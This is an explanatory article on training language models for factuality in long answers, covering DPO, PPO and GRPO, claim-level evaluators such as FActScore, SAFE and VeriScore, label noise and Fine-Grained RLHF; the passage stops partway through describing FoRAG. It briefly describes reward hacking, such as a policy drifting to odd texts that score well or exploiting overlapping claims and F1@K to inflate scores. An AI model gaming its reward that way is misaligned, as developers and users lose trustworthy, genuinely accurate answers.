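# Fine-grained factuality rewards and preference data for long-form language model generation

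## Why long answers need a training signal for each fact

Fine-grained factuality training is a family of methods for reducing false statements in language models' long answers, such as biographies or explanations of a medical condition. Ordinary training from feedback gives one judgement to a whole answer. Fine-grained methods check each sentence or claim separately and use the results to build the training data or the reward.

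Suppose a user asks for a biography of Ilona Varga, an invented botanist, and a model writes:

> (1) Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. (2) She grew up in Szeged. (3) She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1927. (4) Her main work was a catalogue of Carpathian mosses. (5) It won her the Kossuth Prize.

Suppose also that Varga took the doctorate in Prague and never won the prize, so that sentences 3 and 5 are false. If a checker can give only one verdict on the whole answer, either verdict will train the model wrongly on some sentences. A verdict of "bad" makes the model less likely to write any of the five, including the true ones about Szeged and the mosses, while "good" makes it more likely to repeat the false claims about Vienna and the prize. Comparing two answers has the same problem. A second biography with only one false sentence wins the comparison, and training then makes that false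 sentence more likely, along with the true ones around it, and makes the three true sentences in the losing biography less likely.

Real answers are similarly mixed. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 12.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model o3 were incorrect and 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, yet the average answer also contained 7.7 correct claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), a study of legal question answering with retrieved documents, makes the same distinction between a claim-level rate, the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and an answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one such claim. Developers still track both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) uses them to report roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol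 than for GPT-5.5 Instant, on prompts chosen to provoke errors.

### Imitation, preferences and the reference model

After pre-training on large amounts of text, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each successive token (a word or part of a word) in good answers to example prompts. This trains the model to imitate those answers and does not directly reward truth. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but its loss is very high whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, can have a much lower loss. Imitation also has no direct way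 to make a fluent wrong answer less likely.

Preference data supply that missing negative signal. A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A reward model is a network that learns from many such pairs to give any answer a numerical score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

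Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") answer, y_l the rejected ("losing") one, r the score, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance.

Developers then train the model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. Left to itself this goes wrong, because a reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, and a policy under enough pressure will drift to strange texts that score well for bad reasons. That is reward hacking. The standard remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and to charge the policy for moving away from it:

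$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the log ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's probability for it, averaged over answers sampled from the policy. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

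### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that this objective can be optimized without a separate reward model. The best possible policy under the penalty has a known form: it gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a normalizing constant for the prompt. One can turn that around and write the reward in terms of the policy. The constant is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

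$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

- D is the set of preference pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with adjustable weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the same quantity for the frozen reference model.
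- s(x, y) is β times the log ratio of those two probabilities. The log ratio measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and s acts as an implicit reward.
- x, y_w, y_l, σ and β have the meanings given above.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 1. The sigmoid term is then σ(0.3), about 0.574, and the loss falls to about 0.554. The gradient raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

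The problem with the Varga biography comes from π_θ(y|x), the probability of the whole answer. Its log is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, so each preference pair's single weight applies to every token in the answer, including both "Szeged" and "Vienna".

### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning pursues the same objective differently. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the policy writes answers during training and a reward model scores them. A second network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text. The advantage is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO also clips each update to limit how far one batch of answers can move the policy. The value model adds considerable memory and compute because it is typically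 about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well because the reward is usually given only at the last token.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops the value model. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

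For example, four five-sentence biographies of Varga might contain 5, 4, 3 and 2 true sentences, and the reward for each would be its share of true sentences.

| Biography | Reward | Reward minus mean (0.7) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.4 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is about 0.22. In basic GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training raises the probability of the one false sentence in B and lowers the probability of the three true sentences in C. Counting the facts gives each answer a better score, but that score still doesn't identify which sentence was wrong.

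Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in reward into large advantages, which is a problem when the rewards are noisy. If the four rewards were 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, the top answer would get an advantage of about 1.41, slightly more than A gets in the table for a far larger lead. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias toward prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. With an automatic fact-checker, a gap of 0.02 may be entirely due to labelling error.

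### Fresh answers and stored answers

PPO and GRPO train on answers sampled from the model in its current state, which is called on-policy data. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs that developers collected beforehand, often by sampling from the starting model. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two ways of collecting data by fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, sampled either once from the starting model or continually from the current one. The results were close early on, but the continual version later did clearly better on two mathematics benchmarks, presumably because the stored solutions no longer resembled what the model was writing.

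The source of the training answers also matters. In a pilot study on biographies in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to versions of Llama-2 7B. When both answers in each pair were the pre-trained model's own samples, factual precision, the share of checked claims that the evaluator finds supported, rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. When the preferred answers instead came from the same model with retrieved documents, precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%, even though those answers were more accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is probably because such answers contain facts the model does not know, so training on them encourages it to assert unfamiliar things.

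### Why ordinary preference data are a weak guide to facts

Raters can notice an answer's tone more easily than they can check its claims. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another group mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then instructed models to write more or less assertively and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive text. Assertiveness correlated with quality at 0.68, though the correlation doesn't show which of the two affects the other.

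Later evidence on length and detail is more mixed. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users of search-equipped chatbots. Longer answers tended to win, though the association was less than half as strong for simple factual lookups. Answers with more citations also tended to win, and irrelevant citations were almost as strongly associated with winning as supporting ones. Experts seem less swayed by length and citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons labelled by researchers in a scientific question-answering arena. It found no significant effect of length, while a higher citation count slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning. But two of the four language models it tested as judges strongly favoured longer answers, and developers often use such judges in place of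 experts.

Reward models can magnify weak patterns in their data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets, which gives a reward model a statistical reason to treat length as quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of human raters. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for reward models the rate passed 50% on vagueness and jargon. Favouring vagueness is a problem for factuality because vague statements are hard to prove false.

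Newer reward models still have this problem, although the direction of the error has partly changed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them and found that several now penalize wordiness so heavily that they prefer a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. When the correct answer included an expression of doubt, accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. Training a language model on such scores discourages the hedging it should show when uncertain.

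Training on general preference data can make a model hallucinate more. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) ran standard DPO on such data with seven open models. The hallucination rate rose in five, for instance from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B, and fell in two. The exact figures depend on a single judge, GPT-4o-mini, but one would expect mixed results from preference labels that are only loosely related to factual accuracy.

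### Three design choices

Systems that train on facts directly differ mainly in who labels the facts, how finely they divide the answer, and how they turn the labels into a training signal.

Human labels are expensive. Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 for 505 biographies, each of which takes a professional fact-checker roughly nine minutes. Most systems therefore rely on the model's own confidence or on an automatic evaluator that compares claims with Wikipedia or search results. Both substitutes introduce errors. For example, an evaluator counts a claim as supported only if it finds backing in its evidence, so a true claim may count as unsupported if no source mentions it.

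The score also depends on the unit being checked. The Varga biography scores three out of five when checked by sentence. Sentence 3 counts as wrong because it names the wrong city, even though its year is right. Splitting the text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, gives seven: that Varga was Hungarian, was a botanist, grew up in Szeged, took a doctorate in Vienna, took it in 1927, wrote the catalogue as her main work, and won the prize for it. Five of the seven are true. Finer units discard fewer correct facts along with the wrong ones, but they require more checks and create more chances for errors in the splitting.

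Once the labels exist, a developer can average them to rank whole answers into DPO pairs, mark single sentences as desirable or undesirable, mask the misleading sentences within a pair, or feed a score to PPO or GRPO. The average measures only factual precision, and rewarding precision alone can teach a model to say less. For example, a biography that consists only of "Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist" has perfect precision but contains almost no information. Many systems therefore also track the detail level, the number of supported claims in the answer, and some include it in the reward.

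## How automatic evaluators label the claims in an answer

An automatic evaluator takes a long answer and returns a list of labelled claims and a score. Usually, a language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. The evaluator then searches for evidence, a language model judges whether the evidence supports each claim, and a formula combines the verdicts into the score.

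Research on factuality training often uses three such evaluators. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scored biographies against Wikipedia. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to other topics and checked claims with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted it to answers that mix facts with advice, opinions or examples. All three groups wanted to measure finished models, but developers soon used the same scores in training.

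| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | Every atomic fact | Every atomic fact | Verifiable claims only |
| Make self-contained | No | Separate rewriting step, then a relevance check | During splitting, with neighbouring sentences in view |
| Search | Wikipedia passages | Google Search | Google Search, with the claim as the query |
| Judge support | A language model answers true or false | A language model reads the search results | A language model reads up to ten search snippets |
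| Aggregate | Precision | F1@K | F1@K |

### Splitting the answer into claims

FActScore splits an answer into atomic claims, which it calls atomic facts. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues examined averaged 4.4 atomic facts per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The splitter, a prompted language model, leaves pronouns as they are. From sentence 3 of the Varga biography, it might produce "She took her doctorate in Vienna". The pronoun does little harm when the prompt already names the subject, but it makes the claim useless as a search query.

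SAFE starts from nearly the same splitting prompt. A language model then replaces the vague references in each claim and decides whether the claim is worth checking. Song and colleagues found that this relevance check also discards verifiable claims. They also give examples of SAFE splitting text too finely. SAFE extracted separate claims from a text about Longwood House that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and one of the best in the world. Overlapping claims like these count one statement several times in the score, and a policy in training could exploit that to raise its number of supported claims.

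VeriScore splits an answer into claims and rewrites them in the same step. Its model processes one sentence at a time and is also given up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names. It extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the times, places and other details that identify it. Advice, fiction and opinion should produce no claims, and they mostly don't. GPT-4's short stories yielded 0.03 claims per sentence, compared with 2.31 for its continuations of non-fiction books.

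VeriScore's claims keep their details, so they can be coarser than atomic facts. It would probably treat "Ilona Varga took her doctorate in Vienna in 1927" as one claim and give no credit for the correct year if another detail were wrong.

Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare the claims extracted by VeriScore and SAFE and choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The raters preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of 360 judgements. This is good evidence that VeriScore is better at selecting verifiable claims, as its designers intended. But to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the raters objected to.

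### Finding evidence and judging support

FActScore defines support relative to a source the user trusts, not as truth in general. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

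To label a fact, FActScore retrieves Wikipedia passages, puts them in a prompt with the fact and the question "True or False?", and compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to the two answers. One variant adds a second test, which masks the fact's words one at a time and measures the probability that another model assigns to each. Retrieval makes a large difference. When ChatGPT labeled facts without the passages, it put the precision of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, at 82.1%, while human annotators had put it at 42.5%. With the passages in the prompt, the estimate fell to 47.6%.

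VeriScore instead relies on the titles and snippets of Google results, which often neither support nor contradict a claim. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims using the same search results that VeriScore uses. The top result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6% of the time. Taking all the results together, the annotators judged 55% of the claims supported, just under 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Claims were usually judged inconclusive because some part of the claim, or the connection between its parts, was missing from all the results.

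VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single "unsupported" label. In this sample, the evidence was inconclusive for about 94% of the claims with that label. In a separate set, the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era was labeled unsupported because no single snippet mentioned both the stuffed tigers and the era. A training method that treats every unsupported claim as false will therefore penalize many claims that are only hard to look up.

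### Agreement with people, and cost

Human annotators sometimes disagree too. In Min and colleagues' study, two freelancers who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model had written the biographies. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators labelled the same 50 claims and all agreed on 82% of them.

FActScore's automatic version can come within two points of the human score, but which variant does so depends on the model being evaluated. A variant built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model differed from the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for Perplexity, which uses web search. A variant built on ChatGPT differed by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points for the same three models.

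These figures compare averages over many answers, in which opposite errors cancel. ChatGPT labeled single facts more accurately than the LLaMA variant, but its averages were worse for two of the three models because it mostly erred by labeling facts as supported when Wikipedia did not support them. The LLaMA variant's errors were more evenly split between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting facts. Its averages may be good enough for ranking models. In training, the policy learns from each answer's own score, so accuracy on single facts matters more.

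For VeriScore, Song and colleagues compared the verdicts of a small fine-tuned Llama 3 model with the human labels and reported an F1 of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match.

Automatic checking was not always much cheaper than human annotation, which cost $4 per biography for FActScore. VeriScore's original version, which prompts commercial models, cost $1,038 for 400 answers in 2024, or about $2.60 each. At that rate, scoring 10,000 training answers would cost about $26,000. SAFE makes extra model calls to rewrite and filter claims. Song and colleagues estimated that the fixed instructions for those two steps alone cost $1.70 per 100 claims, and that processing 100 claims one after another took 35 minutes.

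Fine-tuned open models remove the fees but are still slow. VeriScore's models took about four hours on one GPU to extract the claims from 400 answers, and another two hours to check 10,000 claims. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore to create a faster metric.

### Precision and F1@K

The last step turns the verdicts into a number. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, write T for the number of claims in an answer and S for the number that the evaluator supports, which is the detail level. Then

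$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad \text{F1@}K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

P is factual precision, and R_K is recall against a target of K supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R_K, and it is zero if the evaluator labels no claim as supported.

FActScore reports only precision, which favours short answers, and it excludes prompts that the model declines to answer. F1@K removes most of the advantage of short answers. At K = 20, an answer with a single claim, marked as supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.05, so its F1 is about 0.10. An answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a lower precision of 0.8, but its recall and F1 are also 0.8.

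Training a policy on F1@K can reward guessing. While S is below K, the formula reduces to 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of support is greater than half the current F1. If an answer scores 0.8, for example, adding any claim with a better than 40% chance of support raises its expected score. Once S reaches K, recall stops growing, and a new claim helps only if its chance of support is higher than the answer's current precision.

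The score therefore depends heavily on the target K, which Song and colleagues set separately for each kind of prompt, at the median number of claims across all the tested models' answers. That gave 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. The answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.70 with K = 26 and 0.89 with K = 11. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead uses the median number of supported claims, which can't be higher than the median number of all claims.

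Models that write briefly lose points when the target, K, is high. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5 out of 100 on VeriScore, while another wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to recall but doubt that longer answers always deserve the higher score. In the 2026 comparison by Amatya and colleagues, changing the source of evidence, the judging model or K affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

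### Evaluators trained to label facts

Prompting a large commercial model for every claim is expensive, so some groups have trained smaller models to label claims. Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *ANAH-v2*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that labels whole sentences, given the question and a reference document. The model first checks whether the sentence contains a verifiable fact and, if not, labels it "no fact". Otherwise it extracts the relevant passages from the document and compares the sentence with them. It then labels the sentence "no hallucination", "contradictory hallucination" or, if the document neither supports nor contradicts it, "unverifiable hallucination". If the document gave Prague as the place of Varga's doctorate and didn't mention a prize, sentence 3 would be contradictory and sentence 5 unverifiable.

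Getting enough labelled sentences was difficult. Gu and colleagues began with *ANAH* (2024), a dataset of about 12,000 English and Chinese sentences with labels drafted by GPT-4 and revised by people. They trained a first annotator on it, then used it to label 13 more models' answers to the same questions. The annotator labelled each sentence several times, and they kept the most common label. A second annotator, trained on the larger set, labelled answers on new topics in the same way, bringing the total to about 822,000 sentences.

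Accuracy on a test set from ANAH rose over the three rounds from 84.9% to 88.2% and then 89.6%, while GPT-4 scored 87.0%. The final model also scored 81.5% on HaluEval and 94.4% on HalluQA, two other hallucination benchmarks, without training on them. Voting removes errors that occur in a minority of the samples, but a mistake that the annotator makes most of the time wins the vote and enters the next training set.

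*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents FenCE, an evaluator trained to label individual claims as supported, contradictory or unverified. Before labeling each claim, FenCE writes a critique, a short explanation of how the evidence bears on the claim. The critique makes it possible to correct a false claim because it can describe what the evidence contains.

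Public datasets of human judgements supplied the labels but no explanations. Xie and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 70B write a critique and then a label for each example, and kept the critique only when the label matched the human one, as it did for 77.2% of the examples. They also had the model search Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph for more evidence on each claim, and kept the new documents in the training set only if they led the model to the original label. A manual check found that 43 of 45 critiques and 44 of 45 sets of documents were accurate.

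FenCE was tested on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets in which people had judged claims against documents. Scores are balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 3 8B scored 66.4% before training, 71.8% after training on the plain labels, and 74.7% with the critiques and extra documents. GPT-4 scored 75.3%. Even the strongest evaluators in this 2024 comparison were therefore wrong about a quarter of the time, although they were given the document to check against. An evaluator that must also find its own evidence can make mistakes in that step too.

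### What label noise does to a comparison

Suppose that answers A and B each contain 20 claims, of which 16 are true in A and 14 in B. A's true precision is 80% and B's is 70%. Suppose also that the evaluator rejects 30% of true claims, mostly for lack of evidence, and accepts 5% of false ones. If p is the true share, a the rate of wrongly rejected claims and b the rate of wrongly accepted ones, the expected score is

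$$p(1-a) + (1-p)\,b \;=\; b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Here that gives 57% for A and 50.5% for B. The errors multiply the gap between the answers by 1 − a − b = 0.65, which reduces it from 10 points to 6.5.

The scores also vary by chance around these averages. If the evaluator's errors are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points, twice the expected gap. A then scores higher about 62% of the time, the two tie about 13% of the time, and B scores higher about 24% of the time. When B scores higher, a preference pair built from the scores would mark the wrong answer as preferred.

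Training can tolerate a fair amount of this noise because correct pairs still outnumber reversed ones, and the random mistakes largely offset each other over thousands of prompts. Developers can also reduce the noise by averaging several runs of the evaluator. If nine runs made independent errors, averaging them would cut the share of reversed pairs to about 6%. Another option is to discard pairs with close scores, since pairs with wide gaps are reversed less often. With 18 true claims against 10, a single run would reverse the order only about 1% of the time.

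None of this helps when the errors have a common cause. Suppose the only account of Varga's early life is a printed local history that no search engine covers. Six of A's 16 true claims are about that period, and none of B's are. Even if the evaluator judges every other claim correctly, it rejects all six, and A loses to B by 10 supported claims to 14. Running it nine times gives the same result each time. Sampling more biographies doesn't help either, because the true claims about Varga's youth count against every answer that includes them. Training then teaches the model to leave those facts out. The same happens with other obscure people, so the errors add up across prompts instead of cancelling.

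Min and colleagues found a small example of this with human annotators. One biography correctly stated that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but the annotator marked the claim as not supported because the fact appears on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper and not on its page about Arbore. Min and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least-known. Most of that drop is probably due to the model's own errors, but shorter Wikipedia pages may account for some of it.

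### Claim-level error rates in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that model's August update, uses a related method on three sets of prompts: a set representing fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looks for errors, and OpenAI reports error rates per claim and per answer. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller new model, had error rates over 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% lower on the other two sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets.

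Subtracting such an error rate from 100% does not give factual precision as FActScore and VeriScore measure it. Those two count a claim against the model when evidence is missing, whereas OpenAI's grader has to identify an error, so a claim that no source mentions may well pass. The card's description of the test does not report how closely the grader agrees with human fact-checkers.

An error rate also needs a measure of detail beside it, such as the number of correct claims per answer, which OpenAI included in its August 2025 chart. In that chart, gpt-5-main had a lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (9.6% against 12.9%) but also fewer correct claims per answer (5.9 against 6.8). The reasoning model gpt-5-thinking did better than GPT-4o on both measures, with 4.5% incorrect claims and 7.2 correct claims per answer. Error rates also vary with the prompts and the model, from under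 1% to nearly 38% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart based on FActScore's prompts and a second public set, LongFact.

Other cards from 2026 give only answer-level rates. For the July release of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported how often answers to user-flagged prompts contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures. Answer-level rates depend heavily on answer length. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of answers with 20 claims contain at least one error.

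The published numbers can also be unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the hallucination rate for Astra in OpenAI's launch post dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later returned to 4.2%. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the test setup and the run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives almost no detail about the internal hallucination test and omits even the number of test items.

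## Rewards for single sentences and tokens (Fine-Grained RLHF and its successors)

An evaluator labels claims, but reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of tokens, so a training method also needs a rule for which tokens a label should affect. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Consider a shorter biography of Varga, whose doctorate dates from 1927:

> (1) Ilona Varga was a Hungarian botanist. (2) She earned her doctorate in Prague in 1931. (3) Her main work was a catalogue of Carpathian mosses.

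Only the date is false. If each word counts as one token, the answer has 23 tokens. Three simple schemes would place their rewards like this:

| Scheme | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0 | 0 | −1 on "mosses" |
| Sentence | +1 on "botanist" | −1 on "Prague" | +1 on "mosses" |
| Token | 0 | −1 on "1931" | 0 |

The whole-answer scheme here gives −1 to any answer that contains an error. GRPO turns that score into the same advantage for all 23 tokens. PPO could in principle concentrate the negative advantage on the wrong year, 1931, if its value model's estimate of the reward dropped at that word. For that to happen, the value model would need to encode when Varga took her doctorate.

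The sentence scheme narrows the error's location to eight tokens. Although "Prague" is correct, it receives the penalty only because it comes last. The token scheme avoids this but needs an evaluator that can identify the exact error.

### Human labels for three kinds of error

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) used sentence rewards for long answers in Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a year in which two people held the office. The model received relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, so a statement counted as a factual error if the passages contradicted or did not support it. The dataset had 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

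Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a small language model, on 1,000 human-written answers. The model then wrote one answer to each remaining training and development question, and crowdworkers marked three kinds of error:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, recorded for each sub-sentence (a stretch of text between commas or semicolons);
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, recorded for each sentence;
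- missing information, recorded for the whole answer.

Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65. The same workers took about as long to compare four answers to a question in pairs, which produced the ordinary preference data for the baseline. Writing a good answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

Two workers annotated a subset of 300 examples. They seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the factuality reward applies to sentences rather than the marked words. About a third of the sentences used to train the factuality model contained an error, and two people labeling sentences at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Agreement was 83% for irrelevance and similar faults in sub-sentences and 85% for completeness.

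A separate reward model learned each kind of error. The factuality model reads the question, the passages and the answer, and gives each sentence +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. PPO then receives the following reward at token t:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t=T^k_j)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

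R_k is the score from reward model k for segment j, and T_j^k is the position of that segment's last token. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The weights w_k were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, so a sentence with a predicted factual error contributes −0.5 at its last token. The final term is the usual per-token penalty for diverging from the reference model.

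PPO passes each reward back to earlier tokens, and in these experiments the reward's weight was multiplied by 0.95 for each token back, ignoring any further discounting. The direct effect of a penalty is therefore about 36% as strong twenty tokens earlier and 8% as strong fifty tokens earlier, so most of it stays within or near the sentence.

#### Results against whole-answer preferences

On 200 test questions, human annotators found fewer factual errors after fine-grained training than after training on preferences. They judged the fine-grained answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. Overall quality was closer, with the fine-grained answers rated better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. This difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be due to chance.

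The factuality reward model classified 74.9% of sentences as error-free before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training with preferences and 81.6% after training with fine-grained rewards. This measure favours the fine-grained policy, which was trained against the same reward model.

The comparison also changes both where the rewards go and what the annotators had to judge. The preference reward model picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, barely better than chance. The completeness model, also tested on pairs, reached 70.9%, and the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Some of the gain may therefore come from asking annotators clearer questions.

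Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of reward placement in a second experiment, on toxic language, which is easier to score than truth. They trained GPT-2 large with both kinds of reward, using the Perspective API as the scorer for each. In the whole-answer version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the sentence version, each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused, which was negative if toxicity rose. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-answer reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differ mainly in when the rewards arrive. Average worst-case toxicity over four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the whole-answer reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text. The researchers tuned the two versions separately, and the sentence version ended up with a weaker penalty for diverging from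 the reference model, which may have contributed to the difference.

The three rewards in the question-answering system conflict with each other. When the weight on relevance rose from 0.2 to 0.4, average answer length fell from about 110 to 75, and the share of sentences predicted to be error-free fell from 86.0% to 76.0%. Without the relevance model, average length rose to 179, and the answers copied long stretches of the passages. Copying is a safe way to avoid factual errors when the evidence is in the prompt, but a model writing from memory cannot do this.

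### Finer checking and finer placement are separate choices

Human annotation was the slowest part of this system, and later work replaced it with automatic evaluators. In *FoRAG*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions from retrieved web pages and compared several levels of detail at two stages.

In the first stage, checking, the evaluator can give a verdict on the whole answer, on each sentence, or on each atomic claim. Splitting a sentence into claims does not record which words each claim came from, so FoRAG combines the claim scores into one score for the sentence.

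The second stage trains a reward model to predict the evaluator's scores, and this model supplies the reward during PPO. The coarser version predicts one score per checked segment, either a sentence or the whole answer, and assigns it to the segment's last token. The finer version predicts a reward for every token and is trained so that the combined rewards in a segment match the segment's score.

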